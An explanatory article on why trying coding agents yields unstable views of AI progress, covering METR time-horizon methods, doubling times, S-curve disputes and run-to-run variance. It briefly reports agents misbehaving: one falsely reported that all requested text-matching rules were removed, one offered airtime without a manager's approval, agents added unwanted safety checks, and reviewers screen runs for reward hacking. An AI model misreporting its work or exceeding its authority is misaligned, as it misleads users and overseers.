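# Why personal experience of coding agents gives unstable judgements of AI progress

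## What happens when people judge AI by trying a coding agent?

A coding agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read files, write and run code, and work through many steps without a person typing each one. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two widely used examples. Programmers, and now many people who don't program for a living, form their view of AI progress by giving an agent some of their own work and looking at the results. These views are unstable. The same person may call agents useless in October and indispensable by January, or finish a single project both amazed and exasperated, while researchers' tests of the same systems show capability rising fairly steadily.

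*Vibe coding toward the incident horizon* (2026), a post on the software engineer Diomidis Spinellis's site, satirises people's mixed reactions to "vibe coding", which means building software by prompting a model and hardly reading the code. It describes the progress as "astonishing" and the failures as "also astonishing", and its user is left wondering whether the system is brilliant or broken.

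### The model and the software around it

The language model is the part of a coding agent that has learned from data. It takes in text and produces more text, but it can't open a file on its own. The software around it sends the model the user's request and a list of available tools. The model replies with text that names an action, such as opening a file or running the tests. The software carries out the action, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. This loop repeats until the model outputs a message that the task is finished or the run reaches a limit.

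Changing either the model or the software it runs in changes the agent, so the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) publishes coding scores for combinations of the two. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra running in Codex and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 running in Claude Code tied at 62 points on its index.

People who have "tried AI" seldom mention which model and product they used, so two people can disagree about "ChatGPT" and both be right. In April 2026 the programmer Simon Willison pointed out that ChatGPT's voice mode ran on a much older and weaker model than most users would guess. He was following up a remark by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that OpenAI's free voice mode fumbled simple questions while its paid Codex model could spend an hour restructuring an entire code base.

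A benchmark gives different systems, including systems from different years, the same tasks and scores them in the same way. On SWE-Bench, a set of coding problems, the best score was 1.96% before an agent named Devin raised it to 13.86% in 2024; by 2025, according to *Agents Write Code Faster, Cheaper*, the leading agents routinely solved more than 80%. Benchmarks also involve many runs. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, runs each model six times on each of more than a hundred tasks, whereas a person trying out an agent usually runs it once on one task.

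### Growth by doubling

Much of the argument about AI progress concerns exponential growth, in which a quantity grows by a constant factor in each equal period. The time it takes to double is its doubling time. Linear growth adds a constant amount in each period. The science review Inference compares a series that adds 10 at each step with one that doubles. The last column here gives the position of the doubling series on a logarithmic scale.

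| Step | Adds 10 each step | Doubles each step | Logarithm (base 10) of the doubling series |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 21 | 4 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 41 | 16 | 1.2 |
| 6 | 61 | 64 | 1.8 |
| 8 | 81 | 256 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 101 | 1,024 | 3.0 |

The doubling series is smaller than the other series for the first five steps, so anyone who stopped looking there would expect the other to stay ahead. By step ten, the doubling series is ten times larger than the other. On a logarithmic scale, equal distances represent equal multiplication, so the distance from 1 to 10 is the same as the distance from 10 to 100. In the last column, the doubling series rises by the same 0.6 every two steps, which is why exponential growth looks like a straight line on a logarithmic chart.

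In *Exponentially counterintuitive*, the epidemiologist Adam Kucharski offers two rules of thumb. Something that grows by x% per period doubles in roughly 72/x periods, so something that grows by 20% a month doubles in about 3.6 months. Ten doublings multiply a quantity by about a thousand.

### Karpathy's reversal

The best documented swing is Karpathy's own. He helped found OpenAI and later led AI at Tesla, so inexperience doesn't explain it. In October 2025 he had just released nanochat, about 8,000 lines of code that build a small ChatGPT-style chatbot from start to finish, and he had found coding agents of little help with it. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, asked him why. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can do any intellectual work a person can.)

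Karpathy had written his own routine for synchronising eight graphics processors during training, and the agents kept pushing him towards the standard component he had deliberately left out. They also added safety checks he didn't want and used outdated interfaces. He concluded, "It's just not net useful." He also said that agents "just don't work" as a substitute for an employee or an intern, and that fixing this would take about a decade. Asked why a decade, he cited some 15 years of watching predictions in the field and said that "it just feels like a decade to me".

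In the same conversation Karpathy called current agents "extremely impressive" and said he used them daily. They had done well on boilerplate and on rewriting part of nanochat in Rust, a programming language fairly new to him, where he had a working Python version and tests to check the result against. Fortune (2025) presented the interview as a sobering assessment and quoted the line "It's slop", which comes a few sentences before "The models are amazing" in the transcript.

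In a post of 26 January 2026, which *LLM Coding Notes* reproduces in part, Karpathy wrote that agents had "crossed some kind of threshold of coherence" around December 2025 and had caused a "phase shift" in software engineering. The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* reports that he went from about 80% manual coding and 20% agents in November to the reverse in December. A month after that post, he wrote in another, which Willison preserved, that "coding agents basically didn't work before December and basically work since". By March 2026 he had built a system in which a coding agent ran hundreds of experiments to improve the training of nanochat, a project on which agents had been a nuisance five months earlier.

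This was less of a reversal than the headlines suggest. Willison noticed in October that Karpathy was using "agent" to mean something like a replacement employee who learns on the job, and argued that agents which run coding tools in a loop had already arrived. Karpathy's January post is about coding and does not change his ten-year estimate for the replacement employee. His verdict on usefulness did reverse, though his list of faults stayed much the same. He still complained that the models made wrong assumptions without checking them and wrote bloated code, 1,000 lines where 100 would do, and he advised watching them "like a hawk". A modest gain in reliability seems to have been enough to change his verdict from "not net useful" to a "net huge improvement".

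Others noticed the same sudden improvement. *November Inflection* (2026), on the software writer Martin Fowler's site, dates the change to the release of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and quotes Willison on models that get "incrementally better in a way that tips across an invisible capability line". It also notes that people who had been too busy with their jobs had time to try the new models over the Christmas break. Some of the December jump may therefore reflect when people tried the models rather than when the models improved.

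### Other users, other swings

A research programmer writing on the mathematician John D. Cook's blog tried to put numbers on the same months. In *An AI Odyssey, Part 4*, from early 2026, the writer estimates that agents helped with 20% of the coding effort "last August and about 60% now". One new capability, which would normally have meant two months of learning an unfamiliar method and library, took four days. That is a speed-up of about ten times. But an earlier post in the series, about an older agent, also reports a tenfold saving, on a complicated reorganisation of code, from roughly the period that the later post rates at 20%. (The older agent also missed many cases when asked to add simple type labels to every function.)

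The figures are compatible because a speedup on one task is different from a speedup on all of the work. If an agent reduced the time for 20% of the work to zero, the whole would go 1.25 times as fast. At 60%, it would go 2.5 times as fast. However, people tell others about the task that went ten times as fast, and the writer calls both percentages a "rough personal estimate".

One person can also see an agent succeed and fail within the same project. *Two Weeks of Working With Coding Agents on One Project*, on a New York University computer science page, describes spending about 15 hours a day, mostly with Claude Code, in early 2026 on software to analyse files in a specialised programming language. The agent wrote "perfect code" when given a concrete enough task, but when left to design something, it made patches instead. It used crude text-matching rules to tell variables from theorems,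 including one that treated any word shorter than three characters as a variable. When told to remove such rules, it left some in and reported that they were all gone. The writer would expect graduate students to produce better code, but also thinks the project would have taken about a month without the agent. Quoting only one of these judgements could make agents look either hopeless or able to halve the time a project takes.

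Trying a coding agent can also lower someone's opinion of AI. *Giving up on the agentic dream*, an undated, pseudonymous post, describes trying hard to get the promised tenfold productivity and ending up disillusioned, though still finding agents useful for long menial edits and small personal projects. That experience shows how useful agents were to one person, but in the subtitle the writer also renounces "embracing exponentials", which concerns growth.

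*On AI Coding and Its Discontents*, published on the computer scientist Cal Newport's site, is more steadily sceptical. It argues that almost every breakthrough "since last summer" has come in code and mathematics, and that even there people struggle to learn how to use the tools well over the long run. Later results on judgement-heavy work partly support the first claim, but the gains on office work described below count against it.

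### Schrittwieser's complaint

Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, objected to two inferences in his September 2025 essay *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again*. People see that AI can write programs but still makes mistakes, and conclude that it will never do the work at a human level. Or they talk to two successive models, notice little difference, and conclude that progress has stopped.

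Some arithmetic supports the second objection. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months for the length of task that leading models can complete. At that pace, a model released two months after another can complete tasks about 1.4 times as long. Someone who asks both models questions that an expert could answer in five minutes will get two good answers and see no progress.

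Schrittwieser compared the mood to the first weeks of Covid-19, when politicians and journalists kept treating a pandemic as a remote possibility well after extrapolated case counts pointed to one. The comparison works for personal experience, because somebody in February 2020 who knew nobody with the disease had made a correct observation that was nearly useless as a forecast. It is weaker as an argument that the AI trend must continue. Epidemiologists knew why cases were doubling (each patient infected several others) and what would eventually stop it. The AI trend is a regularity in past data, and its causes, a mix of money, computing power and research ideas, are much less well understood. Schrittwieser also works for a company that gains if people believe him, and his essay gives no figure for how many people reason the way it describes. Karpathy, for example, does not reason that way.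 In October he listed many mistakes and still called the problems "tractable".

The essay included dated predictions, which are rare in commentary on either side. Schrittwieser predicted that models would be able to work autonomously for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026, that at least one would match human experts across many industries before the end of 2026, and that models would frequently outperform experts on many tasks by the end of 2027.

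The eight-hour prediction came true early on the measure he was extrapolating, METR's time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that an AI has an estimated 50% chance of completing. METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart on 20 February 2026, and *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) puts that model's time horizon at about 12 hours. In May, METR warned that its tasks could no longer reliably measure anything above 16 hours. It has since added longer tasks, in an update published in November as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the latest figure as about a working week.

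However, that measure can't show that an agent can "work autonomously for a full day." METR cautions that an eight-hour horizon refers to tidy, self-contained tasks as a newcomer would face them, not to eight hours of an experienced professional's ordinary job. The gap may be large. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) took horizons extrapolated from general capability scores to METR's scale and compared them with data on real work inside two AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

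The deadline for the prediction about human experts is the end of December 2026, and models again reached the predicted level early on the benchmark. Schrittwieser relied on GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of well-specified office tasks from 44 occupations, in which the score is the share of tasks where a model's output is at least as good as a professional's. When he wrote, Claude Opus 4.1 led with 47.6%, according to Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025). By March 2026 GPT-5.4 had reached 83.0%, as OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports. But when Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, none met the standard the group sets for an employee. METR's staff found none of the evaluations that models designed for them useful, Newsroom America reports. So the prediction holds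 for well-specified tasks, but not for the work that Epoch AI and METR checked.

Schrittwieser's essay incorrectly describes the trend in GDPval as similar to METR's exponential one. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2026), in *GDPval*, found that performance improved "roughly linearly". Exponential growth could hardly last long on this benchmark, since a score of 47.6% can double only once before reaching the maximum. The prediction for 2027 still has a year left.

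### Three questions in one

Most of these disputes mix up three questions that need different evidence. Judging how good an agent is now requires many attempts at a known kind of task, with the model and its software named. Judging how fast agents are improving requires applying the same measure on at least two dates, so a single trial, however vivid, provides no evidence of it. How much an agent helps a particular person depends on their work and skill, the time spent checking, and what would have happened without the agent.

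When Karpathy called agents "not net useful", he was judging how much they helped with one unusual code base. His estimate of a decade was about the speed of progress, and he said openly that it rested on intuition. Readers confused the two questions if they took the nanochat story as evidence for the decade, or his conversion in January as a measurement of how much the models had improved since October. Agents' usefulness to a particular person can change independently of how fast they improve. Agents might handle tasks twice as long every few months and still do nothing for someone who spends the day deciding what is worth building. If they stopped improving tomorrow, the writer on Cook's blog could still go from 60% to 70% by learning how to brief them.

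## How fast is AI capability growing, and how is that measured?

People arguing about the speed of AI progress often cite METR's chart of models' time horizons against their release dates. Whether progress looks exponential depends a good deal on how METR builds the chart and which of its numbers people quote.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR starts with a set of tasks. The set it used for most of 2026 has 228, covering software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) gives "implement this function" and "train this classifier" as typical examples. Each task comes with written instructions and a program that scores the result. A task has to be one coherent piece of work, so METR would count a thousand one-hour maths problems in a row as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

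Next, METR times people doing the tasks. It hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, and typically about four of them attempt each task. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives one very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would. For example, successful attempts of one hour and four hours give two hours instead of two and a half. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid timing and used an expert's estimate, according to Nguyen and Fithian. Because the people it times start each task without prior context, METR thinks its times are probably longer than an expert would need in their own job.

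An agent then attempts each task six times. Reviewers look for runs in which it satisfied the scoring program without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. The time the agent takes doesn't affect its time horizon. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent works for two hours.

Finally, METR fits a success curve to each model's results. It uses a logistic curve, an S-shape that stays between 0 and 1, and plots success against the logarithm of human time:

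p = 1 / (1 + exp(−b · log2(h/t)))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human expert, h is the 50% time horizon, and b determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero, so p is one half. At the 80% horizon, the odds of success are four to one, so b · log2(h/t) equals the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. If b were 0.7, each doubling of task length would roughly halve the odds, and the 80% horizon would be about a quarter of the 50% horizon. A model with a 50% horizon of twelve hours would then have an 80% horizon of about three hours.

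The S-shape is a modelling choice. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applies the method to a collection of mathematical programming puzzles, calls it "a convenient functional form". The paper also tried a curve in which success decays exponentially with human time. The two curves ranked the models similarly and gave similar horizons.

An agent's chance of success can also vary between tasks of the same length, so a 50% horizon doesn't mean even odds on each one. Nguyen and Fithian looked at sets of repeated runs, in which the same AI attempts the same task several times. If each run succeeded independently at the fitted probability, about 60% of the sets would be all successes or all failures. In the data, 83% were. So much of the uncertainty is about which tasks an agent can do, and a smaller part is about chance variation between runs.

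### The doubling time

In March 2025, METR reported that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, the January 2026 revision, put the doubling time at 131 days for models released since 2023. Faisal reports that it was about 3.6 months in the 20 November 2026 update. The last column of the table converts each figure into growth over a year.

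| Estimate | Models | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | about 7 months | 3.3 times |
| January 2026 | since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| January 2026 | since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
| November 2026 | leading models, longer tasks | about 3.6 months | 10 times |

The table's rows cover different years and different tasks, so differences between them don't necessarily mean that progress accelerated. In its January revision, METR added 73 tasks and removed 15, which alone shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. The trend became steeper because the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%.

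Still, the new tasks can't explain all of the speed-up, because the doubling time on the old tasks was also shorter over more recent periods. It was 196 days since 2019, 165 days since 2023 and 109 days since 2024, though the last figure is based on few models. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, an explainer for policymakers, suggests that the pace rose because companies began in 2024 to train "reasoning models", which work through a problem step by step before they answer. November's figure of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is longer than the 89 days in the January revision, so it isn't evidence of further acceleration during 2026.

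For the November update, Kinniment and colleagues added some tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and some that are more open-ended. Faisal reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is among the models that now reach about a working week.

The models did worse on work that called for judgement. When METR asked them to score philosophical arguments, they fell short of people. It also asked them to design new tests of AI, but its staff found nothing they could use. Newsroom America reports that the models had still improved at this task, from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" for newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5. A design can apparently come near METR's grading standard and still be one its researchers wouldn't use.

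One likely reason for the gap is the way companies train the models. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers, and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. This works well when a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. It is much harder for a choice of research direction, which may take months to prove right or wrong. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish. The 3.6-month doubling time therefore applies to work with a checkable result, and nobody has a comparable figure for judgement.

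### How far to trust a single point

METR's estimates for individual models are much less reliable than the trend. In the table below, the first four rows come from the January revision, and the last comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* by Cotra (2026), a researcher now at METR.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval | Upper end ÷ lower end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
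| GPT-4 (first version) | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | 4.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours | 3.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 12.5 |

The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 covers more than three and a half doublings, which is well over a year of progress at 131 days per doubling. The measurement alone therefore couldn't have shown whether the model was on the trend or a year ahead of it.

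Cotra gives two reasons for the width. First, the set contained few very long tasks, and for many of those METR had guessed the human time instead of measuring it. In January it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Second, there were few tasks left that the model couldn't solve. Estimating the length at which an agent fails half the time requires enough tasks that it fails, but Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks above eight hours at least some of the time. By May the problem was bad enough that METR added its warning about measurements above 16 hours.

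Even before that, one or two extra successes could raise a horizon considerably, because few tasks were of the relevant length. *How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025) counted only 14 in the range that mattered for the leading models in December 2025. According to the post, most of these were cybersecurity puzzles and machine-learning exercises, which AI companies train for deliberately, so a rise in the horizon might not carry over to other work.

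METR's own procedures also add some noise. On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake that had affected its published horizons. The mistake was in its regularisation, a part of the fitting that keeps a curve from bending too far to suit a handful of results. GPT-4o's estimated horizon on the same tasks also fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0 when METR switched to different software for running its tests.

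Errors in the human timings affect the estimated doubling time much less than they affect the time horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reworked these timings, which METR treats as exact. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

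An error that multiplies every time horizon by the same number moves the whole line up or down on a logarithmic chart but doesn't change its slope, which is the growth rate. An error that grew with the length of the task would change the slope. ErnestScribbler suggests, but couldn't test, that METR may have given the harder tasks to more skilled people. The human times recorded for long tasks would then be too short, and true growth would be faster than the chart shows.

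*WeirdML Time Horizons* applies METR's method to a benchmark of deliberately odd machine-learning problems and finds a similar doubling time of about five months. Its horizons are much longer than METR's, though, at 24 minutes for GPT-4 and about 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. A claim that a model "has a twelve-hour horizon" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the tasks. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

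### The dispute over an S-curve

Exponential growth in the real world always stops eventually. Bacteria in a flask keep doubling until food runs short, then multiply more slowly and level off, so a graph of their numbers over time forms an S-curve. Growth speeds up until the turning point, halfway up the curve, and then slows down.

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued that an S-curve fitted METR's data at least as well as an exponential. They fitted the S-curve to the time horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. By their estimate, growth was fastest on 6 June 2025 and had slowed since. They didn't offer this as a firm forecast, and they called continued exponential growth plausible. They wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were.

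METR rejects fits of this kind for two reasons. It has seen no sign that growth in the horizon is slowing, and because the left side of an S-curve looks like an exponential, small differences in the early data can produce "wildly different asymptotes", meaning very different levels at which the curve flattens out. The two teams' own fits are an example of this sensitivity. METR also tried an S-curve in its original paper and, according to Ge and colleagues, got a turning point far in the future. Ge and colleagues fitted the same type of curve to overlapping data and put the turning point months in the past.

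Part of the disagreement comes from how each team measured error. Ge and colleagues minimised the squared error in minutes, so a 20-minute miss on a model with a two-hour horizon adds far more error than getting GPT-4 wrong by a factor of two, because GPT-4's horizon was only a few minutes. The newest models therefore determine the shape of their curve. METR fits its line to the logarithm of the horizon, so an error of a factor of two counts equally for every model. Ge and colleagues report a mean squared error of 27 for their S-curve and 340 for METR's exponential, but they acknowledge that the comparison is unfair because METR's line was not fitted to minimise that quantity.

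Later models provide a better test of the S-curve that Ge and colleagues fitted. An S-curve reaches half its final height at its turning point, which they put at June 2025. In their data, the models released on either side of that date had horizons of 94 minutes (OpenAI's o3) and 109 minutes (xAI's Grok 4), so the curve would flatten out somewhere between three and four hours. Claude Opus 4.5 was already above that, at 289 minutes on the same tasks. METR had published this figure in December, seven weeks before the date on the preprint, but the model isn't among the 15 that Ge and colleagues used. Including it wouldn't have settled whether the curve was right, because its interval ran from under two hours to 21 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 is stronger evidence against the curve, because even the bottom of its interval, 5.3 hours, is above the predicted ceiling. By November the leading models had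 horizons of about a working week. These later horizons come from revised sets of tasks, so the comparison isn't exact, but changes of task set have moved recent models' horizons by tens of per cent, and the leading models are now at about ten times the ceiling.

The preprint's second model remained accurate for longer. It treats capability as a product of two technologies, the basic language model and the step-by-step reasoning added on top, each with its own S-curve. The fitted turning points are November 2024 for the basic model and June 2026 for reasoning. The model's projection nearly matches METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026, then levels off while METR's keeps rising. In the November update, horizons were still doubling, which is evidence against the plateau, although less than five months had passed since the projections diverged.

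The idea behind that second model is still plausible even though the fits failed. If several technologies multiply one another's effects, and each starts to improve as an older one runs out, their combined effect can look exponential for years, until no new technology arrives. On this view, anyone who extends METR's line is assuming that breakthroughs as large as reasoning will keep coming, and Ge and colleagues are right that the line gives no evidence about whether they will. METR's warning about asymptotes applies here too, because early data that can't show where a curve will flatten also can't rule out that it will flatten soon.

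### A tenfold rise is not always the same size

Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, do not dispute the exponential trend, but they question METR's assumption that each doubling of the time a task takes a human makes it harder for an AI by the same amount. They tested this assumption on METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs using item-response theory, the statistical method behind many school tests, which estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each candidate together. They replaced METR's straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve.

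The curve was close to straight except for a nearly flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, where tasks are about equally hard for an AI however long they take a person. An AI that can do the 3-minute tasks can therefore do many of the 30-minute ones too. Raising its time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 takes a much smaller improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's chart.

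To check that the flat stretch wasn't a product of using a more flexible curve, Nguyen and Fithian fitted their models to four fifths of the task families at a time and predicted results on the remaining fifth. Their models predicted better than the straight-line version on all twelve scores. Much of the gain came from AIs with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era. The two methods give nearly the same results for the strongest AIs, so the finding barely changes the recent horizons.

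The flat stretch does matter for how people experienced earlier progress. Between 2023 and early 2025 the leading horizon climbed from a few minutes to an hour, and most of that climb crossed the flat stretch. A user could have watched the horizon double twice while the agent's chances on almost any task changed only a little. The reverse could also happen, with the agent's chances changing a lot while the horizon barely moved. The longest tasks in the set take humans 30 hours. No one knows whether difficulty keeps rising evenly with human time beyond that, and Nguyen and Fithian warn that new tasks might bring another flat stretch or an unusually steep one.

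### A second measure, and the choice of unit

Epoch AI publishes an alternative, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It also uses item-response theory, but it combines many benchmarks into a single score and does not express that score in human time. The index is broader than METR's measure but harder to interpret, because a point on it does not correspond to anything outside the index. Hong reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the top scores in November 2026.

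The index is useful for comparing rates of progress. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) describes METR's study of progress inside Anthropic (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that builds better AI). METR found that capabilities there had advanced about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025 (uncertainty range roughly 1.3 to 3 times). Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

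"Twice the pace" on such an index means twice as many points per month, which is different from a claim about doubling time. Whether progress counts as exponential depends on the kind of unit. Nguyen and Fithian calculated a plain ability score for each AI as well as horizons, and after they rescaled the scores, these matched the logarithms of METR's horizons almost perfectly. So the same AIs, on the same tasks, improve by a roughly constant number of points per year in ability, which is a straight line on a chart, and by a roughly constant factor per year in hours, which is an exponential. The success rate on tasks of one fixed length has to level off, as scores on GDPval must.

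Hours are easier to interpret than points because people already buy and sell work by the hour. If agents went from doing a day's work to doing a week's, an employer would know roughly what had changed. But METR's tasks are tidy and have checkable results, so the finding that has held up best is narrow. On well-specified software tasks, the task length at which leading models succeed half the time has doubled every three to five months since about 2023. The claim that AI is getting exponentially more intelligent is much broader, and there is no unit for testing it.

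## Why does an agent seem brilliant one day and useless the next?

Someone who gives an agent tasks about as long as its 50% time horizon should expect a mix of successes and failures, even if the agent never changes and they judge every result correctly. So people's opinions would swing somewhat even if nobody reasoned badly.

### Uneven capability

An agent with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length can succeed every time on some of them and fail every time on others. METR measured GPT-5's 50% time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and looked at its results on tasks that take an expert 90 minutes to three hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of these tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

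Each of these tasks would look like a morning's work to a person. If a colleague does one such job well, you can reasonably trust them with another, but GPT-5's success on one of these tasks was a poor guide to whether it would succeed at the next. This is uneven capability, which means that an AI does some hard tasks well and fails at others that people find similar or easier. Its popular name, the "jagged frontier", comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a 2023 working paper by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Ethan Mollick and colleagues on management consultants who used GPT-4.

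Newer models are still better at some kinds of work than others, though not always the same kinds as older models. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) gave eleven models a day's work in simulated offices where other language models played the colleagues. On average, the agents passed 92.8% of the checks on technical work but 69.7% of those that depended on other people, such as knowing whose approval to get. They passed 61.3% of the checks that called for discretion or fairness.

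In one task, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had to deal with a network broadcast that displaced a local television show. It did everything right in one of three runs. In the other two, it offered an advertiser replacement airtime that the sales manager hadn't approved. Someone who saw only one run could have formed a firm but wrong idea of how well the agent handles such work.

GPT-6.2 Astra, the best agent in the comparison, solved 68.2% of the tasks on a single run. Over three runs, it solved 84.0% at least once and 50.0% every time. If it had an independent 68.2% chance of solving each task on each run, those figures would have been about 97% and 32%. If chance had played no part, both would have been 68%. So, as with GPT-5, it solved some tasks reliably, never solved others, and had mixed results on about a third. It is probably steadier on ordinary office work, because Barres and colleagues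 kept only tasks that at least one of four models had failed at least once.

### Why the same request can succeed and then fail

A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. The model then reads that token along with the earlier text when producing the next one, so a small early difference can lead an agent to a different plan.

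*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) examined 60,000 attempts at coding problems from SWE-Bench. Two runs of the same agent on the same problem often diverged within the first few per cent of the text and then followed different strategies. Turning the randomness setting to zero didn't make the runs identical, because rounding in the processors' arithmetic and the way servers group requests can still change which token has the highest probability.

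One agent in the experiments, built on the model DeepSWE-preview, solved 34.4% of the problems on an average attempt. Given five attempts at each problem, it solved 52.9% at least once and only 15.5% every time. An agent built on a stronger model, Devstral-2, averaged 63.5%, with 76.2% solved at least once in five attempts and 49.1% solved every time. The stronger agent was more consistent, but it still solved about 27% of the problems on some attempts and failed them on others.

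*Capable but Unreliable* (2026) found that successful runs tend to use tools in a similar way, even across different models. On tasks with mixed results, agents sometimes kept to that pattern and sometimes drifted from it. On tasks they always failed, they consistently followed a wrong one. Trying again can help if the agent drifted, but not if the task is beyond its ability, and a user who has seen one failure can't tell which was the cause.

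It isn't clear how much steadier newer models are. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) tested 15 models released over about two years and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy. One part of its reliability score is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs on a task that succeed. This part is 1 for an agent that always succeeds or always fails, and 0 for one that succeeds half the time. An agent that improves from 30% to 70% scores 0.16 both before and after, although any user would notice the difference. Some of the gap between the gains in reliability and accuracy may therefore come from how the paper measures consistency.

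There is some evidence of steadier agents too. In *EvoWeb* (2026), a benchmark of work on changing web applications, Claude Fable 5's grade had a standard deviation of 0.004 between runs. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 it was about 0.025, which is 25 times the gap between those two models' grades. But a steadier agent may not lead to steadier opinions. People probably give an agent harder work once it succeeds at the easy work, so they keep giving it tasks it fails about half the time.

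### Five tasks a week

Suppose an agent succeeds on half of a person's tasks, and the person gives it five unrelated tasks a week. There are 32 equally likely sequences of success and failure. Six contain at most one success, and six contain at least four. So in any given week, there is a 37.5% chance that the agent will look either nearly useless or nearly perfect. Over twelve weeks, the person has an 84% chance of seeing at least one week of each kind.

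In practice the tasks are usually related, because programmers often stay on one project for weeks. Tasks within a project share a programming language, a code base and quirks that may or may not suit the agent. Karpathy's complaint in October 2025, for example, came from his work on a single project, nanochat.

Suppose the agent succeeds on 80% of the tasks in one project and 20% of those in another, and the person spends half their weeks on each. The agent's average success rate is still 50%.

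| Successes out of five | Share of weeks, unrelated tasks | Share of weeks, one project at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.1% | 16.4% |
| 1 | 15.6% | 20.8% |
| 2 | 31.3% | 12.8% |
| 3 | 31.3% | 12.8% |
| 4 | 15.6% | 20.8% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 16.4% |

Nearly three quarters of weeks now have either at most one success or at least four, and a week of five failures is about five times as common as before. Each week also provides less information about the agent's average success rate. In this example, five tasks from one project provide about as much as two unrelated tasks would.

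METR faces the same problem. Its roughly 230 tasks fall into about 80 families of one to 20 fairly similar tasks. In a March analysis of its methods, METR (2026) explained that it divides each task's weight by the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts as much as four standalone tasks.

Comparing two models takes far more tasks than most people would guess. Suppose an old model succeeds on 50% of a person's tasks and a new one succeeds on 60%. If the person gives each model five tasks, the new model does better only 50% of the time, does worse 26% of the time, and ties 24% of the time.

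Researchers usually plan a comparison so that it has a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The number of tasks needed for each model is then about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

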